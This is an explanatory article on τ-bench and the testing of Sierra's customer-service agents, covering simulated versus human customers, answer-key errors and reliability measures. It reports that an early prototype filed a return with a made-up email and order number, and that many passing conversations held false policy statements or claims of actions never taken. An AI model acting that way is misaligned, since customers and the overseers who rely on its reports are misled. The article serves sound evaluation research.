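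## Does a good score show that an agent is ready for real customers?

A high τ-bench score is useful evidence about an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is ready for real customers. People are harder to serve than simulated customers, some of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong, and a success rate doesn't measure how much harm the failures would do. Sierra runs many other tests before it releases an agent.

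### What Sierra adds to a simple agent

Sierra builds its agents with a development kit called Agent SDK and uses models to supervise them. In his June 2024 post, Narasimhan also mentioned a process for testing and improving agents, which Sierra calls the Agent Development Life Cycle.

With Agent SDK, a developer states an agent's goals and limits, and Sierra's software decides which models to call and in what order, an approach programmers call declarative. Clay Bavor, Sierra's co-founder, explained the need for it in a 2024 podcast interview by describing an early prototype. Sierra had given the prototype five steps for handling a return, but it skipped to the last one and filed the return with a made-up email address and order number.

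The supervising models check the main model's work for invented facts, medical or financial advice, and customers' attempts to manipulate the agent. Bavor argues that they are useful because language models are better at spotting errors in their own output than at avoiding them. He didn't say how many errors the supervising models miss.

Zack Reneau-Wedeen, Sierra's head of product, described the testing in MLOps Community's *How Sierra AI Does Context Engineering* (2025), another podcast interview. Sierra simulates each conversation 5, 10 or 15 times and checks how the data changed, much as τ-bench does. Another language model then grades the conversation against a checklist. The most important simulations run automatically before a new version goes live. To test attacks on the agent, Sierra can replace the simulated customer with a fixed script, partly because language models are bad at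 generating the terrible things people say.

Sierra uses ordinary software to protect private data rather than relying on the model. The software limits the agent to what the logged-in customer could already see on the company's website. If this works as Reneau-Wedeen described, a customer who tricks the agent still can't access anyone else's account.

### Sierra's interest in the result

Sierra created τ-bench, a test that simple agents fail, and it sells a more elaborate kind of agent. Bavor himself linked the two, saying the results strongly motivate products such as Agent OS, the platform that includes Agent SDK.

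He also said that 0.61 to the eighth power is about 25%, but it is about 2%. The 25% is GPT-4o's measured pass^8 on the retail tasks. The difference suggests that the agent handles some tasks almost every time, so a company could automate those and keep the rest for its staff.

Sierra doesn't appear to have published a τ-bench score for its own agents, so outsiders can't tell how much its safeguards help. This may simply be because Sierra builds each agent for a particular client and would have to build one for the invented airline.

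Nor can a buyer simply look up the score of the model inside the product. According to Reneau-Wedeen, a Sierra agent may call 10 to 20 models before it gives a single reply. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far rankings depend on the program built around a model. They analyzed 22 benchmarks, including the τ-bench airline tasks, and calculated how reliable each ranking was:

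reliability = variance from lasting differences / (variance from lasting differences + variance from noise)

A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because a model that does well inside one program may do worse inside another. Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by no more than about 0.10. A company therefore needs to test the whole agent it intends to use.

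The test can still be useful despite Sierra's commercial interest. The code and tasks are public, so anyone can rerun the test or look for mistakes, and outsiders have done both. Google DeepMind researchers used the retail and airline tasks as a baseline in their work on bad advice. Hardy and colleagues report that tests such as τ-bench appear in technical reports and system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks).

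In an unsigned 2025 post, Sierra reported that Anthropic had used τ-bench to show progress in its Claude models and had discussed pass^k in its model cards. Sierra also wrote that pass^k had prompted Anthropic to have Claude reason for longer. Sierra benefits from that claim, and the post offers little evidence for it.

### What happened when people played the customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether simulated customers are realistic. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they ran all 165 original τ-bench tasks with people instead of simulated customers.

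The team recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant read a task's instructions, played the customer in a typed conversation with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then filled out a survey. Three separate groups covered the full set of tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

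The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. It scored below 63.6% with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people. These models did not behave in an especially lifelike way, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

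The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being polite and forthcoming. The table compares people with GPT-4o when each plays the customer, and its figures are percentages of the customer's messages.

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

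In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer had it. A human playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took eight turns with the human and three with GPT-4o.

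Some of the 14-point gap may have come from the participants' mistakes. A participant who forgot which card to ask for could have made a correct agent fail, and someone playing a role has less reason to be careful than a customer with money at stake. The team used GPT-5 to screen out careless participants, but in a check of 51 conversations, it accepted 2 of the 11 that a researcher had rejected.

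The study also can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because the participants interacted with only one agent. A company could still use simulators to choose between two agents, but it shouldn't expect the better one to score as well with its customers as it did in simulation.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator more realistic by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

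Other researchers have added the customer's mood to the test. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 tasks in which a simulated customer may be anxious, bitter or exasperated and can leave if the agent asks too many needless questions. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, completed 66.5% of the tasks in all three attempts when one model played the customer but only 31.7% when another did, a larger gap than most of those between leading agents.

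Narasimhan's 2024 post listed more faithful simulation among the improvements τ-bench needed. For its own products, Sierra also has people call in to test new voice models, because it needs real speakers of each language and dialect.

### Errors in the scoring

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o in 2024. It passed tasks in which the customer asks for something the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, because the right outcome is an unchanged database. Its pass^8 would also be 38%, since it behaves the same way every time.

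Zhu and colleagues included the case in a checklist for people who build such tests. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and a passing grade should mean that the agent completed the task. They also warn about tests that search an agent's messages for the right answer, as τ-bench does, because an agent might pass by listing every possible answer.

Deleting the forbidden requests would make the test worse, because a real agent has to refuse some customers. It is fairer to treat 38% as the floor for the original airline tasks. The problem distorted 2024 scores much more than it distorts those of current models, which are near 90%.

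The opposite error, marking a reasonable solution wrong, has been harder to remove. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026), who works at the travel software company Amadeus, looked for gaps in the written rules of the retail and airline tests. The airline's policy forbids changes to a basic economy flight but lets any passenger pay for a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a passenger who upgrades may then change the flight. One agent might offer this two-step solution and another might refuse, and both could defend their choice from the text, but the answer key accepts only one.

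Another rule lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Most agents took this to mean that a customer who kept the reservation couldn't have a certificate, but the answer key included one for such a customer. Three models failed all 12 of their combined attempts at one of the two tasks that depended on this rule.

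Cao found 15 such gaps in the airline policy, affecting 7 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 32.1% of its attempts at those seven. Excluding those tasks would have raised its overall score from 60.0% to 64.5%, but the scores of the two weaker models by less than a point. Seven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the gaps seem to have hidden part of GPT-5's lead. The retail policy had two gaps, but neither affected scores because the store's software blocks the disputed actions.

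Sierra's March 2026 release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of these. It changed the customers' instructions or the answer keys, but not the airline's rules. Cao objects that the new answers contradict each other, since one task now allows the upgrade-then-change solution and another forbids it. The revised tasks may each have a single right answer, but they still don't test how an agent handles unclear company rules, which a human employee would probably ask a supervisor about.

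The newer banking tasks from τ-Knowledge had similar faults. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a check of 2,572 failed attempts against the answer key. Some tasks were impossible for any correct agent because the expected result contradicted the bank's policy or depended on something that neither the policy nor the customer's instructions settled, so early banking scores were somewhat too low. The benchmark's maintainers had already corrected some of these tasks, and the researchers repaired the others.

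Agents also pass tasks they handled badly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check the successful conversations of three models, including GPT-5, for broken rules, false statements about policy or data, claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, and ignored questions or preferences. Depending on the model and the company, 27 to 78% of the successes had at least one such fault. When the researchers counted only successes without faults, no model's pass^4 was above 24%.

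Those percentages are probably a harsh measure. One unanswered question could disqualify a conversation, and the grader was a language model that makes mistakes. But if an agent misstates the refund policy, the customer has a real complaint even if the database is correct. Sierra's checklist grading could catch such an error in its commercial agents. In his 2024 post, Narasimhan proposed that the public test use finer measures of an agent's behavior in conversation, such as tone and style.

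### What repeated success leaves out

Suppose two agents each fail one time in ten. One fails by transferring customers to a human employee unnecessarily, and the other by refunding the wrong card. They could have the same pass^k score, although only the second agent's mistakes lose the company money.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of which consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. All six authors are at Princeton, but Narasimhan is not among them.

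Their measure of consistency differs from pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A hopeless agent can therefore be perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. The other measures cover three things that pass^k leaves out:

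- **Robustness** is how well an agent's success rate holds up when conditions change. The team reworded the instructions, renamed and reordered the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the broken tools and altered data, but many did worse when the same instructions came in different words.
- **Predictability** is whether an agent can tell when it has failed. The team asked each agent how confident it was after a task. If it reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, and its confidence should be higher after successes than after failures. On τ-bench, recent models had improved in both respects. A company could use such an agent's doubts to decide which conversations a person should check.
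- **Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. A language model graded each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity.

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

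Two agents with very different risks can still get the same safety score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of conversations scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.975. An agent that commits a severe one in 2.5% of conversations scores 1 − 0.025 × 1, which is also 0.975. Most companies would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages conceal rare disasters. For the same reason, a company should look at the frequency and severity figures separately.

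They found that overall reliability had improved only a little in two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on the other benchmark, which tests general assistants. They also argue that the standard should depend on whether a person reviews the agent's work. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but a customer-service agent often acts with nobody checking, so a 10% rate of unpredictable failure may be tolerable for the coding assistant but unacceptable for the customer-service agent.

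### Evidence from live service

The public evidence on Sierra's live agents comes almost entirely from the company. In the 2024 interview, Bavor said one client's agent resolved more than 70% of inquiries. He put customer satisfaction at about 4.5 out of 5, in some cases higher than for human staff. He acknowledged that the comparison favored the agents, because the staff often got the hardest cases and customers who were already angry.

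A resolution rate is also a weak measure of accuracy. A customer who believes a wrong answer may leave satisfied, and one who gives up may count as resolved, depending on the company's definition. Because Sierra charges only for results, it has a reason to fix failures that clients notice, but less reason to look for those they don't. There appears to be no public independent study of how often its live agents make mistakes.

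Reneau-Wedeen's account suggests that Sierra doesn't treat benchmark scores as proof of readiness either. When the interviewer crudely dismissed benchmarks, he called τ-bench "really cool" but said the criticism was "roughly accurate" for putting systems into production. Sierra runs its own tests as soon as a new model comes out, and may need to spend days or weeks making adjustments to learn whether the model is better for its purposes. In December 2025 it still preferred to convert speech to text and back for its larger clients, because models that worked directly with speech had made up too much in its production tests.

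Testing also continues after release because customers' questions change from day to day. When an agent hands a conversation to an employee, Sierra's software examines what the employee did and drafts additions to the company's instructions, which the company can accept or reject. Some clients have more than ten people reviewing conversations and looking for improvements full time.
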